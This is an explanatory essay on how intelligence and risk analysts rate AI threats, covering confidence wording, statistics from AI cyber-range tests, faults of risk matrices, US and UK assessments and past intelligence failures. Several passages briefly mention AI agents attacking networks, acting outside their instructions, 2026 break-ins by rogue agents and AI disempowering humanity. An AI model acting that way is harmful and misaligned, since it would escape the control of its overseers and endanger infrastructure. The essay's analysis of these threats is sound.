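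British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using an evaluation tool that covers the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. Complexity and volatility matter a great deal for AI. An analyst with excellent test results and a careful method could still choose "low" because the next model may appear in two months. Analysts also add a short statement of what causes the remaining doubt and, where they can, how to reduce it.

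ODNI's directive bases confidence on similar factors, including the quantity and quality of sources. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an AI attack on the grid is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

American rules on confidence grew partly out of the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. That estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

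Confidence ratings have critics too. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "confidence" can refer to how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, or how much new information could change the estimate. These often go together, but evidence about today's AI models may be very reliable while experts still disagree widely about the models of 2028. A one-word rating can't convey that difference, so the written statement that goes with it is often more useful.

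### One judgement, written badly and well

Here is an invented judgement of a kind that is easy to write and hard to use:

> We have high confidence that hostile actors could potentially exploit AI to disrupt hospitals, and this threat may grow.

A statement that hostile actors could potentially do something, with no date given, cannot be shown to be wrong. "Could potentially" gives no likelihood, and "hostile actors" covers everyone from teenagers to states. High confidence in such a statement is genuine but uninformative, because anyone can be confident that something is possible. The British guidance criticises the same use of "might", where a writer implies a judgement without making one.

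The same analyst could have written:

> It is unlikely (25–35 per cent) that a criminal group will use an AI agent to lock patient records at ten or more English hospitals on a single day before the end of 2027. We have low confidence in this judgement. Tests show that current models can take over weakly defended networks, but we have little reporting on which gangs can get such models without safeguards. We assume no company will release the files of a model as capable as today's best, and we would raise the likelihood if one did.

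This version has an actor, an event, a threshold and a date, so somebody can check it in January 2028. Likelihood and confidence are in separate sentences. The minister can see which fact would change the judgement and ask her staff to watch for it. She can also disagree with the figure, which the first version lacked.

The estimate of 25 to 35 per cent is still a matter of opinion, because better wording doesn't add evidence. A reader may trust the second version too much because it is well written, which is one reason to state the low confidence plainly.

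### No successes in twenty attempts

Test results can help analysts choose a likelihood word, but they are easy to misread when every attempt fails. If a model tries twenty times to take over a simulated network and never succeeds, an analyst might wrongly conclude that it cannot.

Twenty failures in twenty attempts do not show that a model can't do a task. If it succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance that it fails all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Even if the true rate were 10 per cent, twenty straight failures would still happen about 12 per cent of the time.

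Statisticians usually find the success rate, p, at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and treat any higher rate as hard to reconcile with the result. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 14 per cent. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, which here is 15 per cent.

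Twenty failures alone can't show whether "remote chance" or "highly unlikely" is the right term on the British yardstick, because a range from zero to 14 per cent covers the first and part of the second. It would take 299 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the minimum yearly likelihood for the UK's national risk assessment.

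Small success rates also matter more when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. If each has a 14 per cent chance, that rises to 78 per cent. With the cheapest open-weight model in AISI's cost comparison, ten full-length attempts would cost about $12.

The same caution applies to a few successes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with true success rates from about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer version completed it in 6 of 10, which is compatible with rates from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the two versions would differ by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these figures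 alone don't establish it.

All of this assumes that the attempts are separate trials of the situation the analyst cares about. There are several ways for that to be false:

- **The trials differ from the real case.** A real hospital may have worse passwords than the simulated one, or a security team that the simulation lacks. The real rate could then be higher or lower than 14 per cent, and more runs of the same simulation would not reveal which.
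- **The trials repeat one another.** If the model fails each time because it can't get past one particular lock, twenty attempts reveal little more than one. For the question of how many hospitals it could break into, the analyst has tested a single network. With one failure in one trial, the upper bound is 95 per cent.
- **The model has changed.** AISI reported no complete attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, its hardest range. Suppose it had made twenty attempts, which would put the upper bound at 14 per cent. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its finished runs, for which the same method gives a lower bound of 76 per cent.

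Because models change often, an analyst who cites "no successes in twenty attempts" should name the model and the date in the same sentence.

### The risk matrix and its faults

To rank threats on a risk matrix, officials usually number the bands of likelihood and impact, multiply the two numbers and deal with the highest scores first. The method is quick and requires no training. As *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes, people praise it most when there is little or no data, as is the case for most AI scenarios.

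The best-known critic of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst. Matrices were already common in terrorism analysis and construction when Cox (2008) pointed out, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He also showed mathematically that they can rank threats in the wrong order.

This example places two invented AI threats on a grid with five equal bands on each axis. Probability runs from 0 to 1 in bands of 0.2, and impact runs from 0 to 100 in bands of 20.

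| | Probability | Band | Impact | Band | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.19 | 1 | 79 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.19 × 79 = 15.0 |
| Threat B | 0.21 | 2 | 41 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.21 × 41 = 8.6 |

Officials who follow the scores would deal with B first, although A's expected harm is almost twice as large. The two probabilities are nearly the same, but they fall on either side of a band boundary, so B's likelihood band number is double A's. A's impact is nearly double B's, but its impact band number is only a third higher. Band numbers show order, like places in a race, but multiplying them treats them as amounts.

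Very different threats can also share a cell. On this grid, a threat with a probability of 0.001 and an impact of 81 and one with a probability of 0.19 and an impact of 99 both score 5, although the second has more than 200 times the expected harm. Cox found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

The errors get worse when likely threats tend to be mild and severe ones rare. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument, notes that such mixtures are common and that choosing at random can then beat the matrix. A grid with only two bands each way, split at 0.5 on scales that run from 0 to 1, shows how this happens:

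| Invented threat | Probability | Impact | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written invoice fraud | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| AI-assisted extortion of a hospital group | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.14 |
| AI agent disables a port | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The extortion gets the lowest rating because neither its likelihood nor its impact is high, but its expected harm is more than twice that of each of the others. Lists of AI threats often have this pattern, with scams at one end and rare disasters at the other.

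Impact is also hard to rate because it can depend on timing. An AI agent that shuts down a substation may do trivial harm in June but kill people in a January cold spell, so two officials could reasonably choose different impact bands. To deal with this, Britain defines one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and estimates the likelihood of that scenario, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. A reader who mistakes this figure for the likelihood of any such event will think such events less likely than they are.

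A scale that ends too early cannot separate the largest harms from lesser ones. If 100 stands for a national disaster, a disaster ten times as bad also goes in the top band. Willis and colleagues, who studied threats to civilisation, set their lowest band for deaths at "millions or fewer". They also rate damage to ecosystems, to economies and governments, and to what people are able to do with their lives. Counting only deaths would give a low rating to an AI system that killed few people but took important decisions out of human hands.

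The Cabinet Office puts malicious and accidental risks on the same matrix but works out their likelihood differently. For an attack, officials weigh the attacker's intent against capability and the target's vulnerability, then use the yardstick to turn the result into a percentage. AI agents that act outside their instructions are hard to rate as either kind of risk, because officials have no long record of accidents to count and no human intent to assess.

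Defenders of the matrix can fairly say that expected harm is not the only thing that matters, since a minister may sensibly give extra weight to a disaster the country couldn't recover from, or to one she can prevent cheaply. They can also fairly say that the probability of 0.19 in the example would be a guess in real life. But an official who writes down 0.19 can show a range around it and let others challenge it, and that information is lost if the official writes only "band 1".

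Officials can keep the grid and reduce the damage by printing the estimated range beside each entry, or by using bands that grow by a constant factor, such as 0.1 to 1 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent and 10 to 100 per cent. With tenfold bands on both axes, threats A and B would tie, which is vague but better than ranking them in the wrong order. Errors near the boundaries would remain, so nobody should use the scores alone to divide up money.

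### Seventeen assessments with no level of risk

American agencies had a chance to rate AI risks systematically in 2024. An executive order signed by President Biden in October 2023 gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and hospitals, 90 days to assess the risks from AI in their sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, then checked them against six basic steps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, gives the results:

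| Step | Assessments that fully completed it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk from likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 |

Only one of the 17 gave any likelihood. Without likelihoods the agencies couldn't rank the risks, and GAO thinks this partly explains why they didn't match remedies to risks. One agency, for instance, mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

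The agencies said they left out likelihood because of the 90-day deadline, the speed of change in AI and the lack of data. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinated the work, said there was little historical data and that this might not change. But the department had not asked for likelihood in its template, so thin evidence does not fully explain the omission.

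Progress on fixing this has been slow. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still didn't fully cover likelihood. A further framework in November covered impact but not likelihood. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to address this and promised new guidance by the end of March 2025.

In January 2025, days before a second round of assessments was due, President Trump revoked the order that required them. In March the administration began a wider review of infrastructure policy, which paused related work. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open. Completion was expected by 31 March 2027, more than two years after the original finding.

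CISA published a strategy in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the agency will help the White House develop a National Risk Register that "identifies and quantifies infrastructure risks". This could eventually supply the missing ratings. The strategy also directs money to the systems whose failure would do most harm. Officials can judge that harm with much less information about the attacker than they need to rate likelihood. This may be sensible while likelihoods are missing, but it will favour large power stations over small suppliers whose software may be easier for AI agents to attack.

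### Why RAND gave AI no probability

The Department of Homeland Security also commissioned the 2024 RAND study by Willis and colleagues, after Congress asked for an assessment of six dangers that could set back or end civilisation. The researchers gave likelihoods where they could and rated the evidence for each danger separately.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About 6.7 in 100,000 a year | Clear geological record of past eruptions, with gaps |
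| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of objects near Earth |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

Natural pandemics and climate change are better documented than AI, and the researchers put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1 per cent. They thought the danger from AI depended heavily on decisions people had not yet made about its safety and use. AI could cause harm by worsening other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, or by destabilising governments and economies and taking power away from people.

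"Deep uncertainty" means that experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the model that would produce them. The researchers thought averaging expert opinions would not have helped much, because AI is too new and too poorly understood for such estimates to deserve confidence. They also feared that one column of probabilities would hide differences in the evidence, since volcano estimates are based on past eruptions and AI estimates would be based on argument. The estimates for nuclear war illustrate the problem, ranging from a "remote chance" to at least "highly likely" on the British yardstick.

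Governments have to weigh risks against each other even when no one gives a probability. One that spends ten times as much on asteroids as on AI has implicitly judged their relative importance. The researchers propose looking for measures that work across many futures, but officials still have to decide how much to spend on them. A wide probability range with low confidence would at least have shown readers how much that decision depends on which expert they believe.

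In the same year, the department received one report that explained why it gave no probability for AI and another that faulted its partners for leaving likelihood out. The two reports cover different events, so their advice conflicts less than it seems to. A water company can count how often its AI monitoring tool raises false alarms and estimate how often it will miss a real leak, but there are no past cases of AI disempowering humanity to count. An agency can give likelihoods for tool errors like these and write "we do not know" beside the disempowerment of humanity.

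Since 2024, AISI's tests and the 2026 break-ins by rogue agents have also provided much more evidence of what AI systems can do, so RAND's remark about the scarcity of empirical evidence needs updating on that point. They provide far less evidence about whether such events could grow into a catastrophe.

RAND's researchers listed ways to respond to and recover from each of the other dangers they assessed, such as evacuations and stockpiles of food. For AI they wrote "not applicable", because the possible paths and outcomes were so uncertain. That goes too far, since hospitals can keep paper records and engineers can practise running a grid by hand. Either would help whether an AI agent, a criminal gang or a storm caused the disruption.

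## Reviewing the draft, and the errors review is meant to catch

Once an analyst has rated her scenarios, colleagues look for mistakes in the draft before a minister reads it. They can check whether the evidence supports each judgement and whether another explanation fits it equally well, but they can't compare the draft with events that haven't happened yet.

### What American analysts must show

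In 2004 Congress told ODNI to make somebody responsible for ensuring that finished assessments are timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI put the detail into Directive 203, which also contains the American likelihood scale. Several of its rules give a reviewer something definite to check in a draft on AI:

- Analysts must describe how good and how old their sources are.
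- They must separate reported information from their own assumptions, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.
- They must assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could do great harm.
- They must explain how a major judgement differs from the last one they published on the subject.
- They must not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong.

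ODNI's March 2026 public passage on AI has no likelihood words and no longer mentions AI-made disinformation, without explaining why. The classified version may do better on both points.

Under the directive, each agency must also run a programme that grades its products against the standards, and report on it to ODNI every year. Analysts who think somebody has slanted an assessment can complain in confidence to an official called an ombuds, though they must normally try their own agency's procedures first. ODNI's ombuds holds no other post in the office but reports to one of its deputy directors, so an analyst complaining about ODNI's leadership has to trust somebody who works for it.

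### Coordination and recorded dissent

An official at the National Intelligence Council usually prepares the draft of a joint American estimate. Representatives of the agencies go through it line by line, and the agency heads approve the result. A specialist at one agency can catch an error that people at another would miss.

Agencies can also settle an argument by choosing vaguer words. Suppose CIA analysts see a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory is hiding a powerful model, and NSA analysts see a 60 per cent chance. Both can accept the sentence "China may be hiding a powerful model", and the reader never learns that they disagreed. Under Directive 203, analysts should tell the reader about significant differences between agencies. A recorded dissent would give both figures and the reason for the gap, which might be that the NSA trusts an intercept that the CIA doubts.

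Agreement can mislead too, if all the agencies named on an estimate rely on the same defector.

### Devil's advocates and outside teams

When nobody dissents, a manager can appoint someone to do it. In devil's advocacy, according to a summary of the CIA's manual, an analyst builds the best possible case against a view her colleagues hold strongly. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in 1973. The manual also covers exercises in which two teams argue from opposing assumptions, and "red team" analysis, in which analysts reason as the adversary would.

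An appointed critic may have less effect than a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups did more original thinking when they faced a person who really disagreed than one who was playing the part. Some people who heard the role-player mainly thought of further reasons for their original opinion. Experts disagree widely about AI, so agencies shouldn't find it hard to recruit sincere critics, but they would need to invite more than one kind.

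Britain has begun to use outside challenge in its emergency planning. The government tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a red team examine the results, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The exercise covered how well the state could respond, not whether its threat assessments are right.

### Weakness or concealment: a worked example

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the best-known method for comparing explanations and described it in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He complained that analysts pick the explanation they suspect is right, find plenty of evidence that fits it, and stop. Much of that evidence would also fit other explanations.

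Suppose a Chinese laboratory that used to release a model every three months has released nothing for nine. An analyst follows Heuer's eight steps.

1. She lists the possible explanations with colleagues from different backgrounds. The laboratory may have suffered a setback, such as a shortage of chips. It may be concealing a strong model on government orders, or it may be holding a model back for a product launch. She keeps concealment on the list although nobody has seen signs of it, because a well-run deception leaves few signs.
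2. She lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything that she would expect to see but doesn't.
3. She puts the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking whether that item fits each explanation.

| Invented evidence | Setback | Concealment | Product launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new model for nine months | Fits | Fits | Fits |
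| An official praises the laboratory's progress | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Its researchers have stopped publishing papers | Doesn't fit (0.2) | Fits (0.8) | Fits (0.6) |
| It is renting out spare computers | Fits (0.6) | Doesn't fit (0.2) | Doesn't fit (0.2) |
| One source says the army uses an unreleased model | Doesn't fit (0.1) | Fits (0.5) | Doesn't fit (0.1) |

4. She removes the top two rows, because they fit everything. The silence that prompted the question turns out to be no help in answering it.
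5. She works down the columns and looks for evidence against each explanation. Setback and product launch each have two items against them and concealment has one, so concealment is provisionally the likeliest.
6. She asks which items the result depends on. If the single source is wrong, each explanation has one item against it and all three tie.
7. She reports how likely each explanation is, and tells the minister that the case for concealment depends on one person.
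8. She lists what would change her mind, such as the laboratory buying more computers or its researchers publishing again.

The sixth step is probably the most useful here, because a minister who read only the result of the fifth might order sanctions based on a single source.

The numbers in brackets help to show a serious gap in the method. Each is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if a given explanation were true, a refinement that Heuer suggested. Suppose past silences by such laboratories came from setbacks 60 per cent of the time, from product launches 30 per cent and from concealment 10 per cent. The analyst leaves out the doubtful source and, assuming the other items are independent, multiplies each starting figure by the two remaining numbers in its column. Setback gets 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.072, product launch 0.036 and concealment 0.016, or 58, 29 and 13 per cent of the total.

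Heuer's count gave a three-way tie on the same evidence because it doesn't account for how common each explanation was to begin with. If she trusts the source and adds the last row, the probability of concealment rises to 43 per cent and that of a setback falls to 38.

### Does the method improve judgement?

Agencies adopted structured analytic techniques before anyone had tested them much. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) noted how little systematic evaluation the techniques had received.

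*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a controlled trial that randomly divided 50 working analysts at a British intelligence organisation into two groups. One group learned Heuer's method in half a day and then had to use it, while the other could work as it liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. The researchers calculated that he had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the most likely tribe.

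Only 36 per cent of the analysts using the method picked that tribe, compared with 33 per cent of those who didn't use it. With so few analysts, the method's true effect could be anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better.

Analysts who used the method were more likely than the others to consider which facts could separate the tribes (80 per cent against 32) and to check how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions (60 per cent against 4). But only 12 per cent of them used the tribes' sizes, against 52 per cent of the others. Nine of the 25 who used the method reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. Only five followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which the researchers thought sensible.

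A companion analysis of the same 50 people compared the probabilities they gave to the four tribes. These should add up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with the method and 154 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 cut the average error by about a third. Adjusting them and then averaging across all 50 analysts cut it by 61 per cent. Someone other than the analysts could do both steps afterwards in a spreadsheet.

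Supporters of Heuer's method can object that the trial left out its most valuable step, generating hypotheses, because the analysts were given all four. In real work the right explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are messier, and that they see no reason why a method that didn't help with a tidy problem would help with those. Both points are reasonable, and neither side has a trial of that step. One would be worth running for charts of AI threats, where missing a danger may be worse than misranking two known ones.

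It is also hard to know which method people are testing. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so evidence in favour of a hypothesis counts too. Agencies in NATO countries still teach and apply such techniques differently, according to *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025). *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, objects that Heuer blamed psychological bias for bad analysis and neglected plain errors of logic. Ignoring the starting probabilities is an error of that kind.

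### Four misjudged threats

Reviewers can learn from earlier cases in which officials had to assess a threat with little data. The US government has declassified the American estimates below, in whole or in part.

| Case | What officials projected | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1957–1961 | In August 1960, between 50 and 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency | About four launchers |
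| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons in stock, and a reviving nuclear programme | No stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | A banned programme of unknown size | Tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites |
| Pandemics in the UK, 2017 | Up to 750,000 deaths from influenza, and up to 100 from a newly emerging disease | More than 200,000 deaths from a new coronavirus |

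**The missile gap.** After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American estimators had to judge how many missiles it would soon be able to fire at the United States. Spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory, so the estimators worked from what Soviet factories could produce. In 1958 they arrived at 100 missiles by about 1960 and 500 a year or two later. They noted that they had chosen these round numbers to illustrate Soviet capacity, not to predict what Moscow would deploy. Politicians and newspapers dropped the distinction, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap".

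The agencies recorded their disagreement in that year's estimate. The Air Force, which ran most of America's long-range missiles, gave the highest figure for Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high. Satellite photographs then let analysts count launch sites, and by September 1961 they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Soviet leaders had built very few of their clumsy first missile and were waiting for a better one.

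A reviewer could have caught the error where "could build" became "will have". An analyst can easily make the same mistake with AI, for instance by counting the chips a laboratory could buy and reporting the models it will train.

US analysts wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks, after senators asked for one before voting on war. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so recent evidence was scarce. Saddam Hussein's government had hidden weapons in the early 1990s, and analysts assumed it still was. When they found little evidence of weapons, they took this as further proof of concealment. American inspectors who searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

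The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American analysts had not questioned. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the analysts' "over-reliance on a single, ambiguous source", and the summary of the CIA's manual repeats the phrase as a warning. Investigators also described "layering", in which analysts based a new paper on an uncertain judgement from an earlier one but left out the uncertainty. The sign of layering is a flat statement, such as that Baghdad "has" biological weapons, with no mention of who had seen them.

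Coordination had worked up to a point. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's experts on enriching uranium, thought Iraq had probably bought certain aluminium tubes for rockets. But the other agencies outvoted the people who knew most about the tubes. The CIA then published an unclassified paper that month that didn't name the dissenters and dropped the words "we judge that" from many sentences.

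The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. It hid much of this work inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so satellite photographs could not show which was being made inside the buildings.

In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The diagnostic evidence, in Heuer's sense, was where the victims had been, because a leak would strike people downwind while bad meat could sicken people anywhere. In the 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate, and found that most of the victims had lived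 or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

During the 1980s the American government publicly accused Moscow of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, but did not know how large it was. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. The gap is visible in the earlier texts, which make the accusation without giving the programme's size. Readers tend to treat a missing number as a small one, and could do the same with a cell marked "unknown" on an AI chart.

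Analysts who treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment were wrong about Iraq but would have been right about the Soviet Union. No general rule covers both cases, so reviewers have to ask what else they would expect to see if the adversary were hiding something.

British officials expected an influenza pandemic. In the 2017 National Risk Register they also listed newly emerging infectious diseases, but they based the expected scale on outbreaks such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that had barely reached Britain. Neither entry covered a coronavirus that spread widely. The official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had stocked antiviral drugs for influenza but had no national testing and tracing system ready.

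Mengesha and colleagues cite an official review that recommended the government prepare for a wider range of scenarios and pay more attention to how risks affect one another. In the register, one example had come to stand for a whole class of events. A reviewer can test for this by changing one feature of the scenario and asking whether the plan still works. For instance, a plan for AI-assisted cyber attacks might rely on arresting the gang or cutting off its payments, but neither would stop an AI agent acting without a human attacker.

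### Team B, a review that added errors

In the mid-1970s critics of the CIA argued that it was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let three outside panels see the same secret evidence and write competing assessments. The panel that became famous as "Team B" studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its organisers deliberately picked members who took a darker view of Moscow than the CIA did.

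The panel fairly criticised the CIA's analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, but its own projections were often worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was roughly half that. The panel also looked for a Soviet system that could detect American submarines without using sound. It found none, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one already. By that reasoning, the search would have supported the panel's suspicion whether or not it found a system.

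Somebody leaked Team B's conclusions to the press within weeks, and opponents of arms control used them for years. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces. Team B had been pushing for a higher estimate of that pace when the existing one was already too high. Pipes maintained that the panel had read Soviet military doctrine correctly, and some historians think he was partly right.

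The format couldn't show the CIA that it might be too alarmed, because nobody set up a panel to argue that the threat was smaller. An agency would repeat the mistake if it asked only people who fear runaway AI, or only people who dismiss the idea, to review its work.

### Fewer reviewers in Washington

Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut or reorganised several offices that did long-range or review work. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit that had studied long-term military competition since 1973. The Pentagon said it would draw up a plan to rebuild the office in line with its priorities. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision short-sighted. But the office had critics in both parties, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, had complained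 for years about how it spent money on outside research.

The removals at the National Intelligence Council followed a dispute over one memo. In April 2025 the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite a month earlier, when he used an eighteenth-century law to deport alleged members. ODNI released the memo in May in response to a freedom of information request. Shortly afterwards Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

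Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on supporting the president's agenda. The New York Times also reported that Joe Kent, her acting chief of staff, had asked for changes to the memo so that nobody could use it against her or Trump. Her office said he was trying to give a fuller picture.

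Each side accused the other of breaking the rule in Directive 203 that analysis must be independent of politics. Outsiders have more evidence here than in the quarrel over *Global Trends*, because they can read most of the memo. It gives likelihoods, describes its evidence and records a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate. That is roughly what the directive requires. It doesn't prove that the judgement was right, or show what Collins did on other occasions.

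The ODNI staff cuts described earlier followed a plan that Gabbard announced in August 2025, which she said would save over $700 million a year. She called the office bloated and inefficient and said it had failed to stop leaks and abuses of power. Her plan also reduced or merged the office's centres on cyber threats, foreign influence, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity because, she argued, they duplicated work done elsewhere. Senator Mark Warner agreed that the office needed reform but said he had no confidence in her to carry it out.

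Duplicating analysis costs money, but it also lets one agency check another's work. In 2002, the Department of Energy reviewed evidence the CIA had already assessed and disputed its judgement that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges.

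## A worked example: three UK assessments of AI and cyber attacks

The NCSC has published three assessments of what AI will do for cyber attackers, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Readers can check the earlier ones against later events. In the May 2025 edition, the NCSC judged that cyber attacks run entirely by AI were "unlikely to 2027", a forecast that looks easy to score.

All three assessments combine secret and open sources. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" when he presented the May 2025 edition, according to Tech Monitor.

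### The table of January 2024

In the first assessment, the NCSC looked two years ahead. A table shows how much capability AI would add for three types of attacker in each of five activities.

| Activity | Novices: less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime groups | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
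| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Making tools such as malware | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The activities roughly follow the order of an attack. In reconnaissance, the attacker researches the target. Social engineering means tricking people into handing over a password or opening a file. Lateral movement means spreading from the first computer to others on the same network, and exfiltration means copying the data out.

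Each row compares how much different groups of attackers gain from AI at one stage of an attack. Novices gain most in the social engineering row, because a chatbot can write a fluent scam email for someone who couldn't write one before. The exfiltration row has the same entry for every group. Each column shows where one group gains. Organised criminals, for example, get more help from AI with tricking staff and sorting stolen data than with moving around inside a network.

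The NCSC's key has four steps, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift, significant uplift. Few readers would guess that plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". Someone who skips the key will probably read "uplift" in the reconnaissance row as a general word and conclude that states gain at least as much as novices, when the NCSC meant that novices gain more.

Two cells don't match the key. "No uplift" isn't on it, though its meaning is clear. "Realistic possibility of uplift", the entry for what leading states gain in making malware, gives a probability where the other cells give a size. On the British yardstick, a realistic possibility is a chance of about 40 per cent to just under 50. If the gain did happen, it could be anything from minimal to significant, or "uplift" could mean exactly the third step on the key. The NCSC explains part of its thinking in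 the text. AI could produce malware that gets past security filters only if it were trained on good examples, and the most capable states might hold enough of these. The NCSC was unsure whether they did, and it recorded that doubt in a column meant for the size of the gain.

The text and the table are also inconsistent in places. In the text, capable states and most commercial suppliers get "moderate" uplift in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration. The table rates only reconnaissance as "moderate" and gives the other two the higher rating of "uplift". On malware, according to the text, any limited gain is "highly likely" to be restricted to attackers who are already capable. In the table, novices gain more from AI in making tools than organised criminals do. The NCSC may have had different things in mind, such as advanced malware in the text and simple malware in the table,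 but it doesn't say so.

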